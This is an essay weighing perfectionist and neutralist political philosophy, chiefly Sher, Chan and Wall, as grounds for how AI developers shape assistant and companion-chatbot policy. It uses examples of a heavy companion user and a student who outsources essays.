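# The perfectionist case for basing AI assistant policy on judgments about the good life

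## What do perfectionists and neutralists disagree about?

Perfectionism is the view that institutions may act on judgments about which ways of life are good. Mang's Oxford thesis (2015), which defends a moderate version, summarizes the view as the claim that the state should promote the good life. Neutralists reply that reasonable people disagree about how to live, and that institutions should not take sides. Philosophers have mostly debated this question about states, on issues such as drug laws, marriage and arts subsidies, but the companies that build AI assistants also make choices that affect how people live. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as artificial agents that people address in ordinary language and that plan and carry out actions on their behalf. It adds that relationships with assistants should not rest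 on "unwarranted emotional entanglement", a standard that requires someone to decide which entanglements are warranted.

Suppose an adult spends three hours every evening with an AI companion, a chatbot people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. This person has a job, neglects nobody and is content. Their 21 hours a week is some two standard deviations above the average of about 5.5 hours that *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) reports for 467 American and British adults who talk to chatbots for social purposes. Their contentment is still believable, because in the same data, people who were closer to their chatbot also reported a stronger sense of care and belonging, while loneliness varied little with closeness.

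Milder versions of the habit are common. Elon University's survey *The Rise of AI Companions* (May 2026) counts 27% of adult internet users in the United States as AI companion users. The definition is loose enough to include anyone who talks to a chatbot for amusement, and only 9% of the group had used one for romantic chat. Still, 31% of all these companion users consider their chatbot a friend, 77% often or sometimes feel better after talking with it, and 11% would rather talk with it than with friends or family.

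Suppose a student has an assistant write every essay for a degree and enjoys the free time. The university allows this, so the student deceives nobody and takes no unfair advantage. This too is an extreme form of a common practice. According to the *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) from HEPI, a British higher-education think tank, 94% of students use generative AI to help with assessed work. The share who put AI-written text directly into that work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026.

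Perfectionists and neutralists disagree about whether a developer may design against either pattern on the grounds that it is a worse way to live. Neutralists can still support stepping in if the companion user becomes distressed, if the student turns out to be cheating classmates, or if either of them regrets the habit and asks for help with it. The disagreement starts when no such reason applies and the only objection to the three hours, or the essays, is that the person could live better.

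### Judging a life and acting on the judgment

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living. The philosopher John Rawls gave the phrase its current use. According to the entry *Conception of the good* (2014) in Jon Mandle and David Reidy's reference work on Rawls, he meant an ordered family of final ends, which is a ranked set of things a person wants for their own sake, and he assumed that every citizen has one. This conception is usually part of a wider religious, philosophical or moral outlook, which Rawls called a comprehensive doctrine. The companion user may rank calm and being understood above a busy social life. The student may see the degree as a credential and care much more about playing in a band.

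Perfectionism about value is the view that some activities, traits and relationships are good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. Steven Wall's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts it with two rivals. According to hedonism, only pleasant experience is good in itself. According to desire-satisfaction accounts, things are good for people because they want them, or would want them under the right conditions.

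A hedonist has no objection to the companion user's evenings if they are pleasant and will stay pleasant. A desire theorist has no objection if the user wants them and would still want them after a clear look at the alternatives. A perfectionist about value also asks what the user is doing in those three hours and whether it is worth doing. The perfectionist may conclude that talking with a machine is a worthwhile way to spend an evening, but does not think the user's enjoyment settles the question.

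Perfectionists differ over what makes good things good. Some, from Aristotle to Thomas Hurka, identify the good with the development of human nature, particularly capacities such as reason. Others list goods without appealing to human nature, typically including friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. The first group would object to the student's essays because a capacity for reasoning goes unused, and the second because the student finishes the degree without the knowledge the essays were supposed to produce.

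Both accounts have a well-known weakness. A human-nature theorist must say which properties are central to human nature and how developing them explains the value of particular activities, and Wall reports doubts that anyone can do this convincingly. A list theorist must explain why some items belong on the list and others don't, which George Sher, among others, has tried to do. A developer can easily write a list into a policy, but without a rationale the list gives little help with new questions, such as whether a relationship with an AI companion is a kind of friendship.

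Political perfectionism is the further view that institutions may act on judgments about what is good in this sense. If some lives are better than others, then, other things being equal, institutions that help people lead better lives are better institutions. Wall treats this as a presumption that other considerations can defeat. An institution's attempt to help might backfire, for example, or it might be illegitimate even if it worked. The most influential recent critics make the second objection. They grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some ways of living are objectively worse, but they deny that the state may act on that fact.

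In an interview with Marshall, in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, the political philosopher Jonathan Quong supposes that you have most reason to stop watching reruns of your favourite sitcom and learn chess, and that you would be more likely to do so if you treated your aunt's word as binding. It does not follow that your aunt has any authority over how you spend your evenings. Similarly, one can coherently believe that evenings spent with an AI companion are wasted and still think they are none of the developer's business.

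However, the example is about authority, and a developer that redesigns a product isn't giving orders. An aunt with no right to command may still suggest chess. Quong separately objects that gentler methods often rest on a low opinion of people's ability to run their own lives. That objection needs its own defence, because the aunt example doesn't support it.

### What neutrality forbids

Neutralists have to say what exactly an institution must refrain from doing. Wall sets out three common formulations.

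- **Consent:** the state should not promote the good, by coercion or otherwise, unless those subject to its authority consent.
- **Consensus:** the state should not aim to promote the good unless a consensus in society supports its doing so.
- **Justification:** the state should not justify what it does by appeal to conceptions of the good that are subject to reasonable disagreement.

Neutralists usually set aside the idea that policy should affect every way of life equally, as Wall records in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, though he has argued that they dismiss it too quickly. The idea would certainly be hard to follow, since almost any rule about companion chat will weigh more heavily on people who like companion chat.

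Justification is the most natural test for a written policy. A policy document can give reasons for its instructions, and a reader can check whether each reason depends on a contested claim about how to live. The consent and consensus tests require facts that the document does not contain, namely what each user has agreed to and what a whole society believes. An assistant with users in many countries also has no single society to consult.

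The consensus version also permits too much. It would count a state as neutral even if the state promoted a religion, provided a firm consensus supported that religion, and hardly anyone would call such a state neutral. The consensus version also concerns the aims of officials, which are often mixed and hard to see. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) holds that the abstract principles of neutrality carry over from states to AI developers. It runs into the same obstacle, since outsiders cannot fully discern a decision-maker's intent and the consequences of a decision are too uncertain to grade.

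Whether a rule against encouraging users to withdraw from their friends passes the justification test depends on the developer's reason for it. The rule passes if the reason is that isolation damages health, because people with very different outlooks want to stay healthy, but fails if the reason is that human friendship is a higher good than anything a chatbot can offer. The rule's wording and its effect on the companion user may be the same in both cases.

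A test that requires only neutral ends is easy to get around. Suppose a government promotes one religion because doing so keeps the peace. Peace is a neutral end, but the policy favours some believers over others. Neutralists can address such cases by adding a clause that forbids pursuing neutral ends by promoting some permissible conceptions of the good over others. A developer whose AI companion nudged users towards church groups because churchgoers cancel fewer subscriptions would pass the original test but violate the added clause.

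Neutrality protects only permissible conceptions of the good, meaning those consistent with justice, so a neutralist developer can refuse to help a stalker without having any theory of the good life. Critics object that people disagree about justice too, and ask why an institution may act on a contested view of justice but not on a contested view of the good. Quong replies to Marshall that the two disagreements differ in kind. Reasonable people, as he defines them, all accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens, so they share a standard when they argue about justice. An atheist and a devout Catholic who argue about premarital sex probably have no shared standard.

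The contrast is real, but it fits the two cases badly. Two people may both value friendship but disagree about whether a chatbot can be a friend, or both value learning but disagree about whether the student is still learning. These are disagreements about the good between people who share a standard. Quong claims only that disagreements about the good need not involve a shared standard, so neutralists need some further reason to keep such judgments out of an assistant policy.

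### More than one good life

Perfectionists need not believe in a single best life. If the good is the development of human nature, people with different temperaments and talents will do best at different things, one at painting and another at mathematics. If the good is a list of things such as friendship and understanding, some of them may be roughly equal in value or impossible to compare, so a life with much friendship and little understanding may be neither better nor worse than a life with the reverse. Most perfectionists who argue with neutralists today can accept this view, which is called value pluralism.

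Wall even offers a restricted principle of neutrality. When two or more ideals of the good are open to the members of a society and have adherents there, and reason cannot rank one above another, the state should be neutral between them in its support, so far as it promotes the good at all. A developer that followed this principle would not steer anyone from solitary scholarship towards a large family, or from chess to gardening.

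Perfectionists and neutralists both want even-handed treatment for many of the same ways of life. They disagree about those that a reasonable person may embrace but that are still worse than others. Joseph Raz, perhaps the best-known liberal perfectionist, held that some conceptions of the good are "worthless and demeaning" and that political action may curtail them. A perfectionist who applies that description to the companion user or the student has to show that reason ranks the habit below the alternatives. Disliking the habit is not enough, because it may just be an unfamiliar one among the many decent ways to live.

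### How an assistant policy takes effect

A developer that reached such a verdict could build it into several parts of its assistant policy, which consists of the written rules, training goals and product settings that shape how an assistant treats its users. These parts work in different ways.

The most visible part of assistant policy is the written specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's specification contains hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger set of defaults, which apply when nobody has asked for anything else. If the assistant asks by default what the student wants to argue before it drafts anything, the student can still get a finished essay by requesting one, whereas a hard rule against writing coursework would prevent that. OpenAI gives a neutralist-sounding reason for restraint.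 It says that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality very broadly. Yet OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the hard rules, to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

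A developer has to train its model to follow the document. Anthropic has its model Claude use the company's constitution, its counterpart to the Model Spec, to produce training material. This material includes conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. The rankings could reflect a judgment about the good that no one states to a user. Of two friendly replies to the companion user at eleven at night, the one that asks about a friend's birthday might score higher, and over many such comparisons the model would come to favour replies like it.

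Other changes don't alter the trained model. Developers can edit the system prompt, which is standing text that the model receives before the user's first message. In January 2026, OpenAI updated a system prompt to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. Developers can also change product settings, such as memory, tone menus, and how long the model thinks before it answers. That same month, OpenAI shortened some of its thinking times because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, which is a reason a desire theorist could also give.

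Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match its intentions. OpenAI says such gaps can arise when training lags behind its specification, teaches something that contradicts it, misses unusual situations, or generalises in unintended ways. An assistant may therefore favour one way of living although no one decided that it should, and checking the reasons given in the specification will not reveal this.

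A developer also can't avoid influencing users by leaving everything alone, since every assistant has some tone and some way of ending a reply. In March 2026, OpenAI cut back on "teaser-style phrasing" in one model's answers, such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing may well lead the companion user to spend longer with the assistant in the evening, and removing it may reduce that time. A neutralist can accept either result, because the justification test concerns OpenAI's reasons for the change, not how much time the user spends.

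## How does Sher argue that institutions may promote the good?

In *Beyond Neutrality*, the philosopher George Sher (1997) first tries to show that the main arguments for a neutral state fail. He then sets out a conception of the good that he thinks a state could properly promote.

Sher includes the second stage because some neutralists hold that nobody can rationally defend one conception of the good over others, and he thinks the best answer is to produce a defence. The stage may otherwise seem unnecessary, since if nothing supports neutrality, institutions may promote the good whatever it turns out to be. A reader could accept his replies to the neutralists and still reject his account of the good, which would leave institutions permitted to act but with little guidance on what to do.

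Sher makes the fairly modest claim that governments may try to promote the good, just as private individuals may, and that no category of reasons is forbidden in politics. He doesn't think, as Aristotle did, that living well requires taking part in government, or that the state exists to realise some vision of the good. In the book's *Conclusion* he adds that perfectionist reasons are neither the only proper ones nor the dominant ones. Legislators also have to keep order, provide public goods and make institutions fairer.

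### Two arguments from autonomy

Sher replies to two arguments from autonomy, as well as to fears of an oppressive state and doubts about whether anyone can know the good. Autonomy, roughly, is making one's own life through choices among worthwhile options, without coercion or manipulation. The first argument, which Sher (1997) discusses in *Autonomy and neutrality (1)*, is that living autonomously matters so much to everyone that a government will promote the most value by not acting on any conception of the good. Because this is a claim about amounts of value, Sher can answer it by asking how much autonomy people would actually lose.

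He needs a more exact account of autonomy to do that. In *Neutralism, perfectionism and respect for persons*, part of a symposium on the book, Schefczyk (2012) explains that for Sher people act autonomously when they respond to the reasons they have, even if those aren't their strongest reasons. These include reasons that come from their own desires, history and abilities. Sher imagines a man whose marriage will fail unless he gives up his career. The man knows that his talents are modest and his career unpromising, so he may well have more reason to choose the marriage. If he chooses the career anyway, he can still be acting autonomously.

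Sher distinguishes four means of influence: threats, incentives, non-rational shaping of preferences, and the provision of valuable options. Schefczyk illustrates the first three with a man whose friend wants him to marry a certain woman. The friend could threaten never to speak to him again unless he marries her, promise to leave him a house if he does, or keep telling him that other men would die for her. A government provides valuable options when it creates institutions that make a good way of life possible, such as a library.

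The four methods differ a good deal in how they affect autonomy. A promised house gives the man one more reason to weigh, and if he weighs it he is still responding to reasons. A new library gives people more reasons to respond to. Threats and non-rational shaping are harder to defend, but Sher thinks even they can increase autonomy over time, by helping someone break habits that made them less responsive to reasons. Where they do reduce autonomy, he treats it as one good among several, and asks why a government shouldn't give up a little of it for the sake of family life or high culture.

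By itself, the argument from the value of autonomy supports at most caution about means that reduce autonomy. To support a general ban on promoting the good, a neutralist would have to add that nothing improves a person's life unless that person has chosen it, so that any loss of autonomy also means losing the other goods. That premise is hard to believe, and even Schefczyk, who is a neutralist, accepts that an arranged marriage may be rich in valuable experiences.

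Sher discusses the second argument, which concerns respect, in the next chapter, *Autonomy and neutrality (2)*. The neutralist claims that a government must treat each person as a rational agent, and that it fails to do so whenever it tries to advance a conception of the good. On this view, interference could be wrong even if it improved someone's life, and showing that little autonomy was lost would not answer the argument.

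Sher objects that respect is too vague to support such a broad prohibition. He grants that coercing people for their own good is disrespectful. But an incentive could either distract people from the merits of their options or give them a better option to judge. He also asks what is disrespectful about making benign use of non-rational causes if such causes would have shaped a person's preferences anyway.

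Schefczyk tries to make the idea precise. He holds that people have "first-person authority", the right to decide which of their own decent reasons to act on. A reason is decent if it involves no evident falsehood or logical fallacy. Threats, non-rational manipulation, and advice that continues after the listener has heard enough all violate this authority. Incentives don't seem to violate it. If the man won a house in the national lottery, he might find it easier to see that marrying was best for him, and nobody would object to that change of mind.

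This argument is clearer than the one Sher criticised, but it proves less. Schefczyk thinks officials should not use their power to promote contested ideals at all, but his argument from respect only rules out promoting them by threats or manipulation. It gives no reason against paying for an orchestra. He and Sher therefore disagree mainly about the harsher means. Sher holds that before a government uses force to encourage better ways of life, it must ask how likely the effort is to succeed and whether the gains are important enough to override a general presumption in favour of liberty. Unlike Schefczyk, he therefore leaves some room for coercion even against people who have decent reasons for living as they do.

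### Goals that people can hardly avoid

Sher places his theory between two extremes. Subjectivists, including hedonists and desire theorists, trace all value to what people want, choose or enjoy. On the opposite view, an activity's value depends only on its own nature. Sher thinks value depends on facts about the broad capacities that human beings share, and that an individual's wishes don't determine what is valuable.

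Sher starts with a conventional list of goods taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit: knowledge, moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, appreciating true beauty, and having children and raising them well. Christoph Henning, another contributor to the symposium, summarizes Sher's explanation of why these things belong on the list. Good activities get their value from fundamental goals, and those goals arise from fundamental capacities. A capacity is fundamental if its exercise is "near-universal and near-inescapable", meaning that almost everyone exercises it and almost no one could stop.

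Sher finds three such capacities. People try to understand the world, think about what to do and act on it, and form bonds with others. From these he gets the value of knowledge, rational activity and achievement, and close relationships, such as a good parent's with a child. The other goods are derivative. Developing an ability greatly improves a person's chances of reaching the fundamental goals, while moral goodness and a sense of beauty help people notice reasons they would otherwise miss. The argument about beauty is the weakest. Sher maintains that a crude public culture leaves people with a crude grasp of what goes on within and among them, but it is easy to think of perceptive people with terrible taste.

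He also counts happiness and enjoyment among life's goods. A person who does worthwhile things without any pleasure is missing something on his view.

Sher jokingly calls the theory a "poor man's Aristotelianism". He only has to say what nearly all humans do, which is partly an empirical question, and not what is essential to being human. This lets him reject some traditional judgments. Some perfectionists condemned homosexuality as unnatural because it doesn't lead to reproduction. Sher replies that reproduction isn't a universal human goal, since many people have no interest in it, and that strictly speaking it is a goal of certain organs and not of the people who have them. By the same test, having children should come off Parfit's list, although being a good parent to the children one has can stay.

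### Does inescapability explain value?

Sher needs to get from the psychological fact that nearly everyone pursues a given goal to the claim that reaching it is good. He argues that if virtually no one can avoid pursuing a goal, the question of whether people ought to pursue it doesn't arise. This has some force, because anyone who asks why understanding matters is already trying to understand something and so has a stake in the answer.

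But people can ask whether a thing is worth doing even when they can't stop doing it. Someone who washes their hands compulsively may wonder every day whether there is any point, and the washing would be no more worthwhile if everyone had the same compulsion. Social rank is a more realistic example. People nearly everywhere compare themselves with their neighbours and could hardly stop if they tried, yet few would conclude that outranking the neighbours makes a life go better. Sher could reply that concern for rank is only a distorted form of the need for social bonds. He would then be using a further standard to separate the healthy forms of a goal from the distorted ones, and that standard would explain much of why some goals are good. Since he begins with Parfit's list and looks for a rationale afterwards, one may suspect that the list itself is the standard.

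The goods Sher wants governments to promote also go well beyond what people can't avoid pursuing. Everyone has to understand enough to find food, catch a bus and work out why a partner is annoyed, but Sher's goods include great learning and the appreciation of Mozart. To connect the two, he needs the premise that doing better at an unavoidable goal, well past the point of necessity, makes a life better. Many people would accept that premise, but it is a value judgment that no survey of human behaviour could establish.

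The philosopher Michael Prinzing argues that perfectionism is best understood as explaining why certain properties make things good for people, and that it is compatible with hedonism and desire theories as well as with lists of goods. Sher's test might serve as such an explanation. However, the pursuit of pleasure is surely about as universal and inescapable as the pursuit of knowledge. A hedonist could therefore adopt the test, keep pleasure, and treat everything else on Sher's list as a means to it, so the test alone is not a reason to prefer Sher's list to the hedonist's.

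Sher's theory explains fairly well why its goods matter to the people who are supposed to benefit. An institution that promotes knowledge on his grounds can tell people that it is helping them with something they already try to do. This puts Sher closer to the subjectivists than his criticism of them suggests, and Henning notes that he wants to depart from subjectivism as little as possible.

### Contented lives

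Kirsten Meyer, also writing in the symposium, asks what a perfectionist could tell someone who has won enough money by gambling to spend most of life sunbathing on a beach. The sunbather is happy and wants nothing else. Sher could answer that the sunbather, too, tries to make sense of things, makes plans and cares about other people, and that a life of sunbathing leaves these capacities mostly unused.

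The sunbather could accept all of that and stay on the beach. They may have good friends there, and they certainly have pleasure, which Sher counts as a good. To show that the life is worse overall, he would have to weigh the missing knowledge and achievement against that pleasure. His test can't settle this, because goals only pass or fail it, and it doesn't measure how much each one matters compared with others. So Sher can identify what a contented life lacks, but he has trouble showing that it is a bad one. His argument is stronger for his most extreme example, people who sleep in alleyways and trade sex with strangers for drugs. That life lacks nearly everything on his list, though a hedonist would probably condemn it too.

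Meyer thinks the sunbather reveals a dilemma. If perfectionists can justify their view of the good to every reasonable person, neutralists have no objection to it, because they object only to acting on views about which reasonable people disagree. If perfectionists can't, they have no justification for promoting the view. The second half is doubtful, because a sound argument can fail to convince every reasonable person, as often happens in disputes about taxation or punishment. Meyer assumes that a justification for state action must be acceptable to every reasonable person. Sher requires only that a policy's supporters have scrutinised the conception of the good behind it by their usual standards.

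### How much neutralists can accept

Schefczyk also thinks the two camps are closer than they appear, but for a different reason. He divides conceptions of the good into parts that almost everyone shares, such as the belief that pleasure is good, and parts that only some people hold. He takes neutrality to forbid officials from promoting the second kind but not the first. Sher's fundamental goals are near-universal by definition, so they belong to the shared part, and a neutralist may promote them too.

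Officials need not agree on why a goal matters. One may support compulsory schooling because knowledge is good in itself, and another because educated people have access to higher pleasures. Schefczyk calls this a surface consensus, in which everyone finds the policy reasonable but justifies it differently.

For schools, then, perfectionists and neutralists can support the same policy and even give the same reasons for it. But people can share a goal and disagree about what serves it. Nearly everyone wants to understand other people, but many would deny that reading Jane Austen helps more than watching sitcoms. Sher's more controversial recommendations depend on rankings like this one. Schefczyk says that a person may have decent reasons to doubt that a Verdi opera has more aesthetic value than *Pulp Fiction*. He would also oppose an emotional, publicly funded campaign against extramarital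 sex, even if affairs generally made lives worse, so long as some people had decent reasons to doubt that they did.

Schefczyk is surprisingly permissive where he finds no disagreement. He argues that a law against smoking would be compatible with neutrality because not even the cigarette industry defends the value of smoking, which suggests that people don't smoke as part of an autonomously chosen plan. He adds that the law might still be wrong for other reasons, such as its effects on privacy. But many smokers would say that they enjoy smoking and know the risks, and it is odd for a neutralist to overlook them. Sher's presumption of liberty might protect people better here than Schefczyk's neutrality does.

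### Snobbery and equality

Christine Sypnowich, a Canadian philosopher who wants to reunite perfectionism with egalitarian politics, raises what she calls the "old fogey" problem, that perfectionists may present old-fashioned or snobbish tastes as objective values. Some of Sher's examples are open to this objection. He complains that an endless diet of punk rock and sitcoms leaves people ill-equipped to appreciate Mozart or Austen, and in a later essay he describes a heavily tattooed young woman whose choices have limited her to low-paid jobs in coffee houses and bars.

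Sypnowich thinks Sher's theory is defensible despite his tastes. He wants open discussion and room for experiments in living, so a society that followed his theory could come to see the merits of punk rock or tattoos. She also points out that someone with old-fashioned tastes need not look down on anyone. A person who loves Mozart may want as many people as possible to enjoy his music, much as the Victorian designer and socialist William Morris wanted beautiful things and satisfying work for everybody.

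This is a good defence of the theory's general structure, but snobbery is most likely to enter when someone applies the theory. The claim that Mozart develops people's sensibilities and punk doesn't needs evidence about how the music affects listeners. Officials who don't have that evidence will probably rely on their own taste in music.

In his reply, Sher says there is more to his curmudgeonly opinions than Sypnowich allows, but he concedes more on equality. His book had left open whether it is better for a few people to be exceptionally knowledgeable or for the general level to be higher. He now thinks the answer depends on whether knowledge is good for the people who have it or good simpliciter, meaning that it makes the world better regardless of whom it benefits.

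If knowledge is good simpliciter, its unequal distribution matters no more than the unequal heights of trees in a forest. A government that wanted as much knowledge as possible might spend most of its education budget on the fastest learners. The case for concentrating resources is stronger for goods that have value only above some threshold. If a clumsy painting is worth nothing, it makes sense to train a few gifted painters instead of giving everyone lessons.

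If knowledge is good for people, the presumption shifts towards equality, because each person's interests count equally. Sher admits that giving everyone's interests equal weight isn't quite the same as satisfying them equally, though he thinks an argument may get from the first to the second. He now favours the view that things like knowledge are good for people. His theory begins with the psychology that human beings share, so it is naturally read as an account of what is good for creatures with that psychology. He accepts that this gives governments a reason to spread knowledge, achievement and close relationships widely.

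### The student's essays

Perfectionists object that a student who has an assistant write every essay misses out on knowledge and leaves their capacity for reasoning unused. Sher's theory supports both objections. Because Sher now regards knowledge and developed abilities as good for the person who has them, a student who would only ever have written mediocre essays has the same claim to help as a future professor.

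However, Sher's theory supports essays only so far as they lead to knowledge. If the assignments are formulaic and teach nothing, the student loses little by skipping them. What the student does instead also matters. Playing in a band develops an ability and may sustain close friendships, and Sher's test can't rank those goods below a better grasp of the course. If the student spends the free hours on things they barely remember the next day, the loss is easier to establish.

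A developer convinced that the loss was real could use any of Sher's four means. It could threaten to suspend accounts that request finished coursework, or offer extra usage to students who upload their own drafts. It could train the assistant to praise every paragraph a student writes, whatever its quality, which would shape the student's preferences without giving any reason to write. Or it could build a good tutor that argues with students about their drafts. Sher's reasoning most readily supports the tutor, which adds a valuable option without removing any others. It least supports the threat of suspension. The threat would probably fail because the student could switch to another assistant in minutes, and a somewhat better education for one contented adult is a small gain to weigh against the presumption of liberty.

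## What do Chan and Wall add to make perfectionism moderate?

Sher excludes no category of reasons, so he would let a government act on any conception of the good that its supporters have scrutinised by their usual standards. This may alarm even readers who are happy for the state to fund a library, because it seems to let whoever holds power promote an entire philosophy of life. The Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan responds by restricting which judgments about the good a government may use. Steven Wall sees no need for that restriction, but he argues that a government should be even-handed between ways of life that reason cannot rank.

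### Judgments without a doctrine

In *Legitimacy, unanimity, and perfectionism*, Chan (2000) distinguishes extreme from moderate perfectionism. An extreme perfectionist state adopts a comprehensive doctrine, such as Catholicism or Confucianism, and derives its policies from it. A moderate state uses separate, specific judgments about the good that people with different doctrines can share. It also prefers subsidies and taxes to prison sentences, and it works alongside civil society, which Chan calls multicentred perfectionism.

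In *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society*, Mang (2017) describes three kinds of judgment that Chan would allow. Some concern agency goods, which are virtues or dispositions that partly make up a good life, such as practical wisdom, courage and temperance. Others concern prudential goods, which contribute to a good life, such as friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience. The rest concern whole ways of life. Chan's example is the judgment that a drug addict who gives up most other goods to chase elusive pleasures leads an impoverished life. He thinks judgments about agency goods and prudential goods are not open to reasonable disagreement, and that many judgments about ways of life are fairly uncontroversial.

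An outsider can do less to provide agency goods than prudential goods. An assistant can give the student who outsources every essay some knowledge, a prudential good, by explaining the course material well. But perseverance is an agency good, and the assistant can't persevere on the student's behalf. At most it can leave the hard steps to the student, who may or may not persevere.

Chan believes that Rawls's arguments exclude only the extreme version of perfectionism. *A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan* (De Araujo, Mauricio Junior and colleagues, 2024) defends this claim by returning to Rawls's text. Rawls described a strict perfectionism that aims only to maximise human achievement in art, science and culture. He argued that people who had to choose principles of justice without knowing their own conceptions of the good wouldn't risk their liberty for a standard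 of excellence they might not share. But he also described a milder view that counts excellence as one consideration among several, and he conceded that it isn't easy to argue against. He rejected it because the people choosing principles would have no agreed way to weigh excellence against other things, and because vague standards could endanger individual liberty.

De Araujo and colleagues point out that Rawls was testing principles for the basic structure of a society, a role the milder view was never meant to fill. This is a fair reply on Chan's behalf, but vague standards are still a worry, because an official with a small budget for "culture" and no clear idea of what counts as culture can still treat people badly.

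Chan's application of his theory to Confucianism shows how narrow the restriction is. He accepts that a government may promote filial piety, the reverence that children owe their parents, but only for reasons that people outside the tradition could accept, not because it is central to Confucian teaching. In *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang doubts that a government could find such reasons. Many people in the West value parental care and mutual respect without valuing filial piety, and it is hard to see why they should start unless Confucianism already appeals to them. Chan answers that open discussion among people of different backgrounds may change filial piety into a value they can all recognise. Mang thinks it would be premature to promote it before that has happened.

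If Mang is right, judgments pass Chan's test largely by being general, and general judgments give less guidance. An assistant advising a woman on whether to move home and look after her father could assume that family ties matter to her life, but not that daughters owe their fathers obedience, a claim some users will believe and others will find offensive.

### Legitimacy and civility

Neutralists often argue that a government may legitimately use its power only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, and that reasonable citizens will never all accept grounds that include a disputed view of the good. Chan denies that legitimacy requires everyone to accept each policy. Reasonable people also disagree about justice, yet few would call an inheritance tax illegitimate merely because some thoughtful citizens consider it unjust. If a fair vote can settle the tax, it is hard to see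 why one can't also settle whether to subsidise a theatre. Quong replies that people who argue about justice at least share a standard, but people who argue about theatre budgets usually share one too.

Chan also explains why the losers of a vote can accept losing. When citizens debate Confucian values one at a time, supporters of Confucianism can "win only in regard to specific policies", in a phrase that Mang quotes. Someone who loses the vote on the theatre may win the vote on the nature reserve, and neither vote makes anyone's philosophy official. This explanation assumes a fair way of making decisions, which citizens of a democracy have and chatbot users mostly lack.

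Chan's main reason for keeping comprehensive doctrines out of policy is civility, an attitude of concern for the common bond between citizens who disagree. He thinks a state that promoted the whole of Confucianism would damage civility. Sungmoon Kim, another theorist of Confucian politics, objects that this reasoning leads back to neutrality. If citizens must offer one another reasons that all of them can share, and this requirement takes priority over the content of their policies, Chan's position seems to differ little from Rawls's.

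Mang replies that it depends on how one understands civility. Rawls treats it as a moral duty, so citizens who breach it act wrongly whatever good they achieve. Someone who treats it as one important value can weigh it against others and accept some friction for a worthwhile policy. The reply makes Chan's position consistent, but its drawback is that a sufficiently confident government could decide that civility should give way.

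### Wall on restraint and agreement

In *Perfectionism*, the opening chapter of *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint*, Wall (1998) defends the thesis that political authorities should help create and maintain the conditions in which people can best lead worthwhile lives. This thesis is broader than some other definitions of perfectionism, and it doesn't commit him to maximising excellence in art and science or to forcing people out of bad habits.

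The restraint in the book's title is the neutralist requirement that citizens set aside their own views of the good when they justify political decisions. Wall calls this the bracketing strategy. In *Political liberalism and the bracketing strategy* (1998) he traces it to the idea that to justify a conclusion to someone, you must start from premises the person can accept. Justifying a political decision to every citizen would then require premises that every citizen can accept. Because their religions and philosophies conflict, citizens would have to bracket their differences and argue from what they have in common. A councillor who thinks music enriches people's lives, but knows that some voters disagree, would have to defend the town's music school on other grounds, such as jobs.

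Wall argues in *The rejection of the bracketing strategy* (1998) that nobody has made a convincing case that the councillor does anything wrong by mentioning the music. In his view, a pragmatic argument for restraint and an argument from the nature of political justification give a conscientious citizen no moral reason to hold back. He takes an argument from toleration more seriously, because toleration has moral value. But he points out in *Toleration, reasonable rejectability and restraint* (1998) that being tolerant is different from being nonchalant, because a person who doesn't care how others live has nothing to tolerate.

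Tolerance requires convictions, and it seems possible to tolerate something while still expressing disapproval of it in politics. A developer could disapprove of romantic chatbots, say so in its published guidelines, and still let adults use them.

Wall also holds that neutralists overvalue the goods that come with agreement and undervalue others, a criticism he repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Agreement makes cooperation more stable, and people resent a rule less when they accept the reasons for it. But if the town closes its music school because the residents can't agree that music matters, the children who would have learned the violin lose that chance. Wall thinks neutralists give such losses too little weight.

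A neutralist could answer that agreement gives the town the right to act at all, so it can't be weighed against violin lessons as if it were just another benefit. Wall would then have to fall back on his claim that no argument for giving agreement this special status succeeds. He accepts that the failure of those arguments supports perfectionism only indirectly. A reader might reject the bracketing strategy and still think that governments are too clumsy to improve anyone's life.

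Wall and Chan disagree about comprehensive doctrines. According to Mang, Wall is puzzled that Chan insists on moderation in Chan's sense, since a comprehensive doctrine could explain why civility matters and why nobody should impose the doctrine on others. Mang grants that such a doctrine might exist, but doubts that citizens would ever agree on it or use it to justify their politics to one another. A government that announced only the doctrine's uncontroversial parts would be concealing its real reasons. So the choice between Wall and Chan may affect how honestly a government can explain its policies much more than which policies it adopts.

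### Ideals that reason cannot rank

Wall's restricted neutrality principle, from 2010, limits perfectionism in a different way. It requires a state that promotes the good to be even-handed between its members' ideals when reason can't rank them. It doesn't require a government to revive an ideal that no longer has followers, or to promote any ideals at all.

Unlike ordinary neutrality, which applies whenever reasonable people disagree, Wall's principle applies only when neither side has the better case. A contemplative religious life and a life of political campaigning are plausible examples of ideals that reason can't rank. An assistant that followed the principle would give equally good help with planning a silent retreat and planning a rally, though it needn't recommend retreats to every campaigner.

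The principle depends on someone judging when reason can't rank two ideals. An official who is sure that campaigning is the nobler life will think reason does rank them, and will conclude that the principle doesn't apply. It therefore mainly restrains people who already recognise the limits of their own judgment. Chan's requirement of wide acceptance is cruder, but outsiders can more easily check whether it is met.

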